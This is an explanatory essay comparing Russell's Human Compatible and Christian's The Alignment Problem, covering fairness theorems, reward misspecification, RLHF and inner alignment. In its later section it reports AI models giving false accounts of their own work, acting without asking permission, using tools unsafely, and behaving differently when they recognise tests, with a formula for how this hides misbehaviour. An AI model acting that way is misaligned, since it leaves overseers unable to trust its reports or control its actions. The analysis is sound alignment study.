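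Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no algorithm can avoid the problem. They used scores that are probabilities instead of high-or-low ratings, and set three requirements. First, of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30 percent should reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Second, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups. Third, non-reoffenders should also have the same average score in both groups.

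The core of the argument takes a few lines. Let $x$ be the average score of reoffenders and $y$ the average score of non-reoffenders. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a group's average score must equal its base rate, so

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = p \quad\text{or}\quad p\,(1-x) = (1-p)\,y$$

The second and third conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same for both groups. If $p$ differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when $x=1$ and $y=0$, which means that the score predicts everyone perfectly. Otherwise, the groups must have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even slightly relaxed versions of the conditions require data close to one of those two cases. The result applies equally to human judges and software.

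The theorem doesn't establish which kind of fairness matters more, because that depends on what a court does with the score. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the table's first group serve an extra 2.4 months on average, compared with 0.8 months in the second. If the rating instead gets people more support after release, the same gap benefits the first group. The base rates themselves may also be distorted, which neither proof can be used to detect. Recidivism in this kind of data usually means a new arrest, so the base rates are distorted if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct.

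### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The Transparency chapter is about models whose reasoning people can't read, and its main story comes from a project in the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recounted it in 2015. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors. (The measure is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived.)

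A colleague was training a less accurate system that wrote its conclusions as rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma makes pneumonia so dangerous that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment brought their death rate below average. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to hospital faster.

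Made-up numbers show why a true pattern could kill people. Suppose 11 percent of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5 percent of those with asthma, because they get intensive care. Without it, 25 percent of them would die. A model trained on the records correctly predicts 5 percent, so a hospital that relies on it sends asthma patients home, and a quarter of them die. In symbols, the model has learned the first of these probabilities and the hospital needs the second:

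$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \qquad\qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

The records contain almost no information about the second, because doctors hardly ever sent such patients home.

This is a misspecified objective with no reinforcement learning involved. The model was trained to forecast outcomes under existing care, but the hospital wanted to decide what care to give. Caruana (2022) makes the same distinction in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. An insurer that only needs forecasts can use the model as it is, but a hospital has to repair it first.

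The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they worried about errors they didn't know about. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy was safe.

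Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that people can read. It adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few terms for pairs of facts:

$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \ne k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

A doctor can look at the curve for age or the value for asthma and change anything that makes no sense. On data from 14,199 patients, the model again showed the asthma pattern, and it also linked chest pain and chronic lung disease to lower risk. It scored 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, which are hard to interpret, at 0.846.

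So the readable model was no less accurate in this case. The differences in accuracy are small, though, and each patient's record had only 46 entries, such as age and blood pressure. A network that processes text or images takes in thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually, so nobody can check it by looking at one curve per input.

### A pigeon, some trees and a television

In "Agency", Christian moves on to systems that act, and spends as much time on psychology and neuroscience as on computers. The Reinforcement chapter explains temporal difference learning, a way for a system to learn from changes in its own predictions before any reward arrives. In his example, a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance on Monday that it will rain on Friday, and on Tuesday lowers it to 60 percent. Tuesday's forecast is probably better, so the forecaster can learn from the difference without waiting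 for Friday. If $V(s)$ is the predicted future reward in situation $s$, the update is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is any reward received in between and $\alpha$ sets how fast the system learns. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the prediction for a situation like Monday's drops from 0.80 to 0.78.

Christian calls what followed one of his favourite stories in the history of science. Neuroscientists had recorded dopamine neurons firing when a monkey unexpectedly found food, but the firing faded once the monkey had learned to expect the food, even if it was still hungry. Peter Dayan, who had worked on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, saw the data with his colleagues and recognised the pattern as the term in square brackets. Dopamine seemed to signal that things were going better than predicted. Christian says this is still the accepted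 account, with many complications.

The Shaping chapter is about what to do when rewards are rare. The psychologist B.F. Skinner and his colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. They planned to feed it the first time it swiped at a wooden ball, but they ran out of patience waiting for a swipe. They then began rewarding anything that slightly resembled one, starting with a look at the ball, and required a little more each time. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of its box.

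The first method failed because an untrained pigeon is very unlikely to make a good swipe by luck. Suppose that a good swipe takes five correct movements in a row, and the pigeon makes each of them one time in ten. It will produce the whole sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. If the trainer instead rewards the first movement until the bird makes it reliably, and only then requires the second, the bird has at least a one-in-ten chance of success at each stage.

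Machines trained from reward alone have the same difficulty, but intermediate rewards also create loopholes. Christian's example is a program that Danish researchers trained in the 1990s to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. It earned points for progress and lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles, like the boat in CoastRunners. Christian's friend Tom Griffiths made the same mistake as the researchers when he praised his young daughter for sweeping up. She tipped the dirt back onto the floor so she could sweep it up again.

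McCluskey had doubts about the related idea of a curriculum, in which a system starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. He suspected that this mostly compensates for weak systems and will matter less as developers use more computing power, but he agreed that the choice of goals to reward is important.

The chapter's most useful example for alignment is a simulation from the early 1990s by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Their agents lived on a grid with food, predators and trees. Each was born with its own reward function, which set the reward for food and the penalty for predators, and it learned to collect more reward during its life. Offspring inherited their parents' reward functions with random changes. Natural selection shaped these functions over seven million time steps, without anyone choosing what the agents should find rewarding.

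Some odd preferences survived. Certain agents liked food only if they approached it from particular directions. Littman said that when the researchers corrected this apparent defect, the agents became so good at eating that they "ate themselves to death". Other agents liked being near trees, where predators couldn't reach them. When young, they were clumsy at staying there, so they still wandered off and found food. With practice they got better at it, until they never left the trees and starved. By then they had already reproduced and passed on the preference. Ackley called this "tree senility".

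In the simulation, evolution selects reward functions that lead to offspring, and learning selects behaviour that leads to reward. The two processes are compatible while the agent is a poor learner but conflict when it becomes a good one. The same reward function that was safe in a weak agent killed a stronger one. The simulation is therefore a small model of inner alignment, with evolution as the training process and the liking for trees as the goal it produced.

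The simulation is only an analogy to modern systems. Ackley and Littman could read each agent's reward function directly because they had given it one. A trained neural network has no separate reward function to inspect, and it may not have a well-defined goal at all. The simulation shows that a selection process can produce goals that fail as skill increases, but not that training a large network usually produces such goals.

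The Curiosity chapter is about rewards that a system generates for itself. In 2015, DeepMind published a system that learned to play dozens of Atari games, many of them better than a human tester, but scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb, jump and dodge through a long sequence before earning any points, so random play never found a reward to learn from. People manage because they want to see the next room. DeepMind added a bonus $N$ for images the system had not seen before, so that it learned from

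$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{game}} + \beta\,N(\text{image})$$

with $\beta$ setting how much novelty counts. According to Christian, the system could then play most of the game.

Novelty is a misspecified objective too. When researchers put a television screen in a maze, a curious agent turned towards it and stayed there, because the changing picture gave it more novelty than the maze did. One group at Berkeley tried counting only what the agent can affect. They trained a network to predict, from two successive frames, which action the agent had taken between them. The television picture doesn't help with this prediction, so the network learns to ignore it. Christian didn't think the field had a unified answer yet.

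### Driving lessons, a backflip and a hot dog

"Normativity" introduces methods for teaching machines what people want. Imitation is the simplest. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a small neural network to steer using examples of his own driving, then let it steer an army vehicle for two hours between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie. The network didn't control the pedals or change lanes.

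Imitators have trouble recovering from mistakes. If the network has a 1 percent chance of a noticeable steering error each second, it has about a 45 percent chance of making at least one in a minute. The error leaves the car at an angle that a competent driver never ends up at, so the training data contain no example of how to recover, and another error becomes more likely. To address this, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell switched control at random between the person and the program, so that the program's mistakes put the car in bad positions while the person was still there to demonstrate the way back.

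The Inference chapter covers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind observed behaviour. This method requires someone who can demonstrate the task, and few people could control every joint of a simulated robot through a backflip. Writing a reward function for a backflip is also hard, but almost anyone can recognise a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a training method that needs only this ability.

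The robot begins by moving at random. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like the goal. They can also call the pair a tie or skip it. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot to get high scores from the reward model. The robot's new movements supply the next clips, and the comparisons and both kinds of training run at the same time.

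A single formula turns choices into rewards. Let $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ be the two clips, and let $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ be the reward model's score for what the robot observes and does at moment $t$. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

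If the first clip's scores add up to 2 and the second's to 1, the formula gives the first a 73 percent chance. Only the difference counts, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Chess uses the gap between two players' ratings in a similar way to predict who will win.

Training then adjusts $\hat r$ to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \log \hat P[\,\text{chosen clip} \succ \text{rejected clip}\,]$$

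where a tie counts as half a choice each way. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more. People also make careless mistakes, however obvious the answer is. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers were random, which means the model never gives any clip more than a 95 percent chance.

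A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons. The researchers provided this feedback themselves in less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 comparisons. It did less well on Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons, and never got past the first level of *Qbert* with human feedback. Later work reduced the amount of feedback needed. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports a double backflip from 300 comparisons, using a reward model that processes a whole sequence of movements, so it can track how many times the robot has turned.

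The most instructive result came when Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of what the game rewarded. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model was reasonable for the early clips it had learned from, but the agent moved on to behaviour nobody had judged. A learned reward function can be misspecified, just like a handwritten one. Continued feedback helps because people can object to new behaviour when it appears.

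Developers later used this method, now called RLHF, to train chatbots, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. The backflip made Christian hopeful, but he didn't assume the method would scale easily. He told Wiblin and Harris that it would be much harder to show someone two imaginary front pages of the *New York Times* from 2030 and ask which portrayed a happier world.

The last chapter, Uncertainty, includes Russell's argument that a machine should be uncertain about its own objective. It also covers uncertainty in a model's predictions. An image classifier may report a 90 percent chance that a picture shows a hot dog, but that number doesn't show whether the picture resembles anything in its training data. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani found a simple test: run the classifier many times on the same picture, switching off a random part of the network each time. A prediction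 that stays near 90 percent deserves more trust than one that jumps between 20 and 99. Christian connects this to the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car's software kept changing how it classified her.

He also describes inverse reward design, in which a machine treats even a handwritten reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. In a situation unlike those the designer had in mind, the machine should consider what else the designer might have meant, and perhaps ask. This brings back the difficulty about human error. If a driver reaching for a drink bumps the button that turns off the autopilot, Christian thinks the car is probably right to ignore it, but a car that can ignore the button has to judge correctly when a press was accidental.

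### What a reader could do afterwards

A careful reader of Christian's book should be able to recognise most of these ideas in a news story or research talk, explain what problem each one addresses, and look up who developed it. That is a lot for a book aimed at the general public. McCluskey called it an "excellent initial introduction" to AI risk, or to AI in general, for almost anyone. *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, a review from West Point's Lieber Institute, described it as an "accessible, comprehensive look under the hood" of machine learning, and Virginia Dignum reviewed it favourably for *Nature*.

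The book does not teach readers to derive or implement these ideas. One reviewer, who had checked the book for errors, ranked the Transparency chapter above any machine-learning textbook they had read in a long time, but noted that it contains no equations or code. A reader can finish the Fairness chapter knowing that two reasonable standards conflict and still be unable to calculate the 6.7 percent in the table above. Reproducing the backflip would require the formula and the loss, a simulator, two neural networks, a reinforcement learning algorithm and enough practice to diagnose a failed attempt.

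McCluskey's remark about word embeddings is evidence that a reader could implement at least something from the book. But the fix he discussed is one line of algebra, and he said only that he could "mostly" work it out. He was also comparing Christian's explanations with those in a book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, so he was not a beginner.

The same caution applies to Shah, who compared the book to a literature survey. He already knew most of the book's ideas and often who had come up with them, but he enjoyed learning how those people arrived at them. A survey is very useful to someone who can read the papers it describes, and the book's stories may help a beginner remember which papers to look for.

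Shah also wrote that in the chapters on reinforcement learning, the connections to alignment "aren't always explicit", although a knowledgeable reader can make them. This matters more to a beginner than to Shah, who could see the starving agents as a case of inner alignment because he already knew the term. A newcomer might remember the example without knowing that there was a research literature on the problem, or what to search for to find it.

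## What picture of the field did each book give, and how has it held up?

Each book gives a fairly definite idea of what alignment research is, but the two ideas differ. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes one mistake in the foundations of AI and one research programme to correct it. In *The Alignment Problem*, Christian covers many lines of machine learning research, from biased word embeddings to the long-term risk of losing control, and treats them as a single subject.

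| | *Human Compatible* | *The Alignment Problem* |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Machines optimise a fixed objective, and people can't state one correctly | Systems learn something other than what people meant |
| Who works on it? | Russell's group and its allies, who want help from economics, psychology and philosophy | Researchers in fairness, transparency, reinforcement learning and safety |
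| How do present harms relate to future ones? | Social media is an early, mild case of the same mistake | Bias and medical errors lead by small steps to the larger risks |
| What does progress look like? | New foundations and, eventually, a theorem | Experiments that work, on gradually harder problems |
| How will powerful AI arrive? | After several conceptual breakthroughs | By extending current methods, as Christian said in 2021 |

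### One mistake or a family of problems

Russell calls the standard model a dead end and wants to replace part of AI's foundations. He cites a 1960 paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had just watched a checkers program learn to play far better than its creator. Wiener warned that if people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

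Christian told Wiblin and Harris that when he first suggested that research on fairness and research on long-term safety were one project, about half of the people he spoke to agreed. Dario Amodei, one of those who agreed, thought the technical connection was underappreciated. Christian reasoned that people want a machine-learning system to do what they intend, whether it is a parole formula with six parameters or a language model with a hundred billion. He put the chapters on bias first as an "on-ramp" for readers who had never worried about self-driving cars, let alone superhuman machines. By 2021, in his own assessment, his view had aged well, and he pointed to papers that people from the two communities had written together.

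The thesis fits some of Christian's chapters better than others. The pneumonia model and the CoastRunners boat did well on the measure their designers chose but badly on what the designers cared about. The COMPAS dispute is different, because people disagreed about what makes a score fair. The theorem shows that no score could satisfy both sides, and a machine that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would still have to choose between them.

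Russell connects the present to the future mainly through social media, which he calls a foretaste. He thinks algorithms that changed their users to get more clicks led to the resurgence of fascism, among other things. But an algorithm's incentive to change its users depends on how its developers train it. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that social media companies used to rank feeds and notifications with supervised learning, which estimates how likely someone is to respond to each item now. Facebook later adopted reinforcement learning for notifications so that the system would also count delayed effects, such as people getting annoyed and turning notifications off.

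Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a moderate article has a 10 percent chance of getting a click and leaves the reader unchanged. An extreme article has only an 8 percent chance, but it raises the chance of a click from 10 to 12 percent on each of the next 50 visits. A system that maximizes only the next click shows the moderate article. A system that maximizes total clicks shows the extreme one, because its expected total is 6.08 clicks, compared with 5.10 for the moderate one. Russell's argument describes the second system. The first could also make people more extreme, but only as a side effect, so it is a weaker early example of a machine that manipulates people to reach its goal.

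Russell spends a whole chapter arguing with sceptics, whereas Christian didn't want his book to become a debate. He told stories and let readers reach the conclusion themselves, and he wasn't much interested in interviewing people who thought advanced AI was a century away. A newcomer who reads only Christian will therefore meet few serious opponents of alignment research as a whole.

In his *Book review* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander valued *Human Compatible* partly because of Russell's standing, which he took as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth a book. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* gave readers a wider range of people to identify with. Christian told Wiblin and Harris he hoped the book would be a "signal flare" for undergraduates and even high school students deciding what to do with their lives, and he suggested ways into the field through law and cognitive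 science as well as computer science.

### Learning what people want

Both authors think the central problem lies in the objective, and that the remedy is to have machines learn what people want. Christian applies this diagnosis beyond AI. He told Wiblin and Harris that climate change is an alignment problem, because societies maximised profit and output and left sea levels out of the reward function. He accepted Wiblin's objection that everyone can already see that problem, and that it persists because some groups benefit from it.

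That exchange shows a gap in the remedy the two books share, since even a perfect model of everyone's preferences doesn't settle conflicts between those preferences. Russell discusses the difficulty without solving it. Christian had planned a tenth chapter on systems that serve people with conflicting values, but he ran out of time and space when the book was already about 18 months late.

Russell also predicted, according to Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, that commercial pressure would favour his approach, and this has partly come true. He expected people to pay for machines that are good at learning preferences, and machines built on the standard model are poor at it. In 2022 Russell wrote that the standard model would become "progressively untenable" in real-world applications because nobody can specify objectives completely.

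At first, chatbots confirmed this. Nobody could write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers turned to RLHF. Christian saw its promise early. When Wiblin asked him in 2021 which recent work interested him, he named OpenAI's research on fine-tuning language models with human feedback for tasks such as summarising.

But the standard model remained in use, because companies adopted preference learning without the uncertainty that Russell thought made it safe. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer or run a test, developers also went back to rewards they could write down.

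### Goals that nobody wrote down

A designer can choose the right reward function and still get a system with the wrong goal, if that goal earned just as much reward during training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this problem inner alignment in a paper from June 2019, four months before *Human Compatible* came out. Researchers call the problem of choosing the right reward function outer alignment.

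Imagine training a robot to leave mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. In every training maze, a green sign hangs over the exit. One possible robot learns to head for exits and another learns to head for green things. Using $J$ for expected total reward and $\pi$ for each robot's policy, the two compare like this:

$$J_{\text{training}}(\pi_{\text{exit}}) = J_{\text{training}}(\pi_{\text{green}}) \qquad\qquad J_{\text{new mazes}}(\pi_{\text{exit}}) > J_{\text{new mazes}}(\pi_{\text{green}})$$

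The reward function is correct, and more training in the same mazes wouldn't help, because both robots already earn the maximum reward. They behave differently only when somebody hangs a green sign elsewhere. The second robot, if it is capable, would then navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

An assistance game doesn't remove this problem if a neural network has to learn to play it. In every training round where Harriet approved of what served her, a network with the goal of serving her would behave exactly like one with the goal of getting her approval.

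Shah thought Russell left out inner alignment because of how Russell expected people to build powerful AI. In a comment under his summary, Shah sketched a machine inspired by the book, though he stressed that the sketch was his own and not Russell's. The machine reasons with explicit beliefs and plans, using planning algorithms that programmers wrote and can inspect. Neural networks only supply low-level input, much as eyesight does for people. Programmers also put the objective in directly, so only outer alignment matters for such a machine.

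Shah himself could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone, and he thought researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind implicitly believed this. In that case, inner alignment would be a real problem. He pointed out that other graduate students at Russell's centre were already working on problems besides the objective, such as robustness and transparency.

Russell comes close to the subject in one passage, which a reader quoted in reply to Shah. He writes that "we would be toast" if we had to work out how to control a machine that was already intelligent, because a black box might as well have arrived from outer space. He also considers it obviously a bad idea to use methods guaranteed to produce systems that nobody understands, such as simulated evolution of programs.

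Training a large neural network differs from evolving programs, but Russell's objection applies to both, because developers get a capable system without knowing how it works. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Russell (2023) described large language models as opaque, with unknown internal principles of operation, and said this causes severe problems for safety and regulation. So the field now faces something close to the task he had hoped it could avoid.

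Christian did better on inner alignment, though almost by accident, since he delivered his manuscript in October 2019, only months after the paper that named the problem. He describes the simulated creatures that starved among the trees, which Shah recognised as an example of the problem. His transparency chapter is also relevant, because looking inside a network is one way to find a wrong goal. In 2021 he was encouraged by progress on image-recognition networks but thought the tools for large language models were about five years behind the models.

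### Is a reward a goal?

Some alignment researchers have since made a more basic objection, which is that treating a reward function as a statement of the system's goal is misleading. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning shows why. Suppose a network with internal numbers $w$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the reward is $R$. Training then changes the numbers by the rule

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,R\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

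The last factor is the direction of change that makes the same action more likely next time, and $\alpha$ sets the general step size. The reward only scales the step, so a reward of 2 moves the numbers twice as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. In this version the network never receives $R$ as an input, and there is no $R$ once training ends.

On this view, the CoastRunners boat could have learned to circle in the lagoon without having points as a goal. It hit some targets there while acting more or less at random, and each update made similar actions more likely. If it had never come across the lagoon, it would never have learned to circle there, however many points circling was worth.

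The objection weakens some of Russell's language, such as his statement that a content-selection algorithm, "like any rational entity", learns to change the user's mind in order to maximise its own reward. A trained network needn't pursue reward in that way, although a program that explicitly searches for the highest-scoring action, as a chess engine does, does pursue its score. But the objection is no reason to worry less, because if a network's tendencies depend on what it happened to try during training as well as on $R$, getting $R$ right guarantees even less. Christian quotes Michael Littman, who helped create the tree-loving agents, making the related point that "it's not the reward function in isolation that's meaningful."

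### Breakthroughs or scale

In 2019 Russell thought that algorithms, not hardware, were holding AI back. According to Shah's summary, he thought breakthroughs were needed for machines to understand language and common sense, accumulate knowledge as human cultures do, organise actions into hierarchies, and manage their own mental activity by choosing what to think about next.

Russell thought it "quite unlikely" that AI would succeed in its long-term goals within a few years, but he warned against relying on such forecasts. He gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and invented the nuclear chain reaction that same day.

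Progress in language came first, largely from making existing systems bigger. By Christian's figures, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had around 60 million connections, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, nearly 3,000 times as many. He told Wiblin and Harris he was surprised how directly developers could scale up an existing design without seeming to hit a limit. His book covers the older word embeddings but has little on Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. He said a rewritten version would cover them in more depth.

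By late 2026, agents built on trained language models could finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. These advances took new ideas, such as using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. Christian had predicted something similar in 2021, when he said that training a model to fill in missing text would eventually reach its limits and that developers would combine language models with systems that plan ahead.

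But developers mostly didn't write separate modules for hierarchy or for managing thought, and the models that plan learned to do so. Shah's doubt about Russell's list was therefore well founded. It matters more for alignment than for forecasting, because nobody can inspect a planning module in these systems to find the objective.

Christian noticed another difference between the theory and the products. Papers on assistance games describe one human, H, who builds one robot, R, a relationship he thought suited a hobbyist hacking in a garage. GPT-3's users, however, reached the model through a service that OpenAI could cut off at any time, and they couldn't retrain it at will. With a commercial model, it isn't obvious whether H should be the user, the business that pays for the service, or the developer.

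Russell still doubts that language models are enough to reach human-level AI. In a January interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he said they were reaching their limits. He described reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that work systematically through many possible steps. He thought these were closer to human-level AI but would probably need more new ideas. He gave a 25 percent chance that the necessary breakthroughs would arrive before the investment bubble burst.

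His remark about limits looks premature after the progress of the next eleven months, though he may still be right that matching people in every respect needs new ideas. He also told Handelsblatt that the 25 percent scenario was in some ways worse, because people would then have machines more powerful than themselves and no way to control them.

### Deception, permission and tests in 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had got worse in two areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls the combination potentially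 dangerous and credits OpenAI for stopping, but argues that a private company shouldn't make such a decision.

A reader of *Human Compatible* would recognise Astra's failure to ask. Russell's robot asks because it is unsure whether its plan is good for the person, and Astra evidently lacked a strong enough tendency to do the same. But the accounts of the cancellation don't establish why. The model had reportedly improved on an older fault, laziness, so perhaps training rewarded finishing tasks and gave too little weight to asking first. That would be a misspecified objective, as both authors would expect. It is also possible that the training objective was sound and the model acquired a different goal, which would look the same from the outside.

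In 2021, Christian was less worried about machines deceiving people than about machines producing "bullshit". A liar has to know the truth and want someone to believe something else, while a bullshitter says whatever works. His example was an OpenAI robot that had to move an object to a certain point but moved it to a place that only looked right from the camera's angle. He expected deception to come later. Astra's false reports about its own work could be either kind, and both mislead a user who relies on them.

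Checking what goes into training may not reveal an unwanted goal. In the maze example, the training looks fine until somebody moves a sign.

Checking the finished model has its own difficulty. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew when someone was evaluating it. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of real tasks, recognises a share $r$ of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers will then measure a rate of

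$$(1-r)\,m$$

If $m$ is 5 percent and $r$ is 80 percent, the measured rate is 1 percent. If a later model recognises 90 percent of tests and is otherwise no better, the measured rate falls to 0.5 percent and the model seems twice as safe.

The formula assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, which isn't always true. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed earlier in the year, Claude Mythos 5 did real damage partly because it believed its surroundings were simulated. Recognising tests can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. An assistance game doesn't model this problem, because it has no separate testing stage and the robot works from the start for the person whose reward it shares.

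### What Russell and Christian did next

Russell has updated the book once, in a UK edition published on 28 September 2023 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023*, 2023). It adds 26 pages on developments since 2019 but keeps the first chapter's remark that success in the next few years is quite unlikely. His emphasis was different in his Senate testimony two months earlier, when he called progress extremely rapid and said many researchers felt that general AI was on the horizon.

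By then he was also talking about goals that systems acquire in training. In a talk that the blog New Savanna (2023) transcribed that April, he distinguished goals that anyone could pursue to everyone's satisfaction from goals about the person who has them, like Harriet's wish for coffee. The second kind is a more serious problem for systems trained to imitate people, because people also want things like power for themselves. Russell said it would be "arbitrarily bad" for increasingly capable systems to learn such goals, and argued that imitating humans is not alignment. This concern is much closer to inner alignment than anything in his account of the standard model.

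His practical proposals have moved towards regulation. He told Handelsblatt that companies should have to prove their systems are safe, but that "safe" is hard to define for a system with countless uses. He therefore suggests red lines, which are specific things AI must never do, such as copying itself without permission, posing as a human, or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Any such list has the same weakness as LeCun's safeguards, because it covers only what somebody thought of. It makes more sense as a minimum test, since a company that can't guarantee its system will stay within even these limits can hardly claim to control it.

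Russell's reaction to the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was "I think it's about time". The Information quoted him in an article titled *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The headline is probably a criticism of current methods, though it sounds like a retreat from *Human Compatible*. In January, Russell had told Handelsblatt that researchers now had first answers and a theoretical framework for building AI that provably benefits people.

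Christian later did some of this research himself. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), he and his colleagues examined the reward models used in RLHF. A language model's vocabulary is finite, so they could score every possible one-token answer to questions about values (a token is a word or part of a word). They did this with ten publicly available reward models and looked at which answers scored highest and lowest.

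Christian and colleagues found large differences between the rankings that reward models produced, even when the models were trained for similar purposes, which suggests they are not interchangeable measures of what people prefer. The scores also depended on how the researchers framed the question, and they favoured common words. Some models showed troubling biases about groups of people, possibly as a side effect of training them to prefer harmless answers.

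This research connects the topics of Christian's chapters on bias, transparency and human preferences, and it tests the remedy he and Russell share, which is to learn the objective from people. Somebody still has to check the reward model that results. Testing reward models on one-token answers is unusual, though, because developers train them to judge whole replies. Models that disagree about single words might agree more about paragraphs.

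## Which courses, textbooks and reading lists sent newcomers to these books?

Alignment courses seldom assigned *Human Compatible* or *The Alignment Problem*. The books appear more often on lists for people just becoming interested in the field, and student groups have given copies away. These choices show what organisers thought would help newcomers, but not what anyone read. Computer science students could also find Russell's argument in his textbook.

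### The argument in Russell's textbook

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, from 2009, already mentioned existential risk from AI. In the first chapter of the fourth edition, from 2020, they argue the case themselves, telling students that the standard model has been useful but is "probably not the right model in the long run".

One of their examples is a self-driving car. If safety were its only objective, it would never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. So somebody has to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth, and how much the car may annoy other drivers or shake its passenger. Even in chess, where the rules define winning, a machine that could act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to make noise while the opponent is thinking.

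Russell and Norvig say that a wrong objective is easy to fix in a laboratory by resetting the system, correcting the objective and trying again. But they think this won't work for increasingly capable systems in the real world. Facebook's change to its ranking software is a partial counterexample.

The first chapter also covers the gorilla and King Midas problems and refers students to later chapters for the technical material. Chapter 16 covers the off-switch result, chapter 18 covers assistance games, and chapter 22 covers inverse reinforcement learning. Chapter 27 discusses the difficulties that people's choices reflect their preferences only through a complicated psychology and that those preferences may be inconsistent.

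A student who reaches chapter 18 in order has already worked through probability and decision-making, so the textbook comes much closer to technical training than *Human Compatible* does. But Russell and Norvig admit that almost all of its technical material still belongs to the standard model, so students can learn most of the book and treat the warning as a preface. The textbook also defines the value alignment problem as making the objective people put into a machine match their true preferences, which leaves out inner alignment.

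The first chapter summarises the off-switch result by saying that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". One reader of the *Artificial Intelligence* excerpts on the forum LessWrong objected that a designer could reward a machine for switching itself off. That is true of machines in general, but the theorem is about machines whose only objective is the human's. Even for those machines, the quoted claim is too strong, because uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask only if its plan might be bad, as shown by the example of the robot choosing between a hotel worth 5 and one worth 15.

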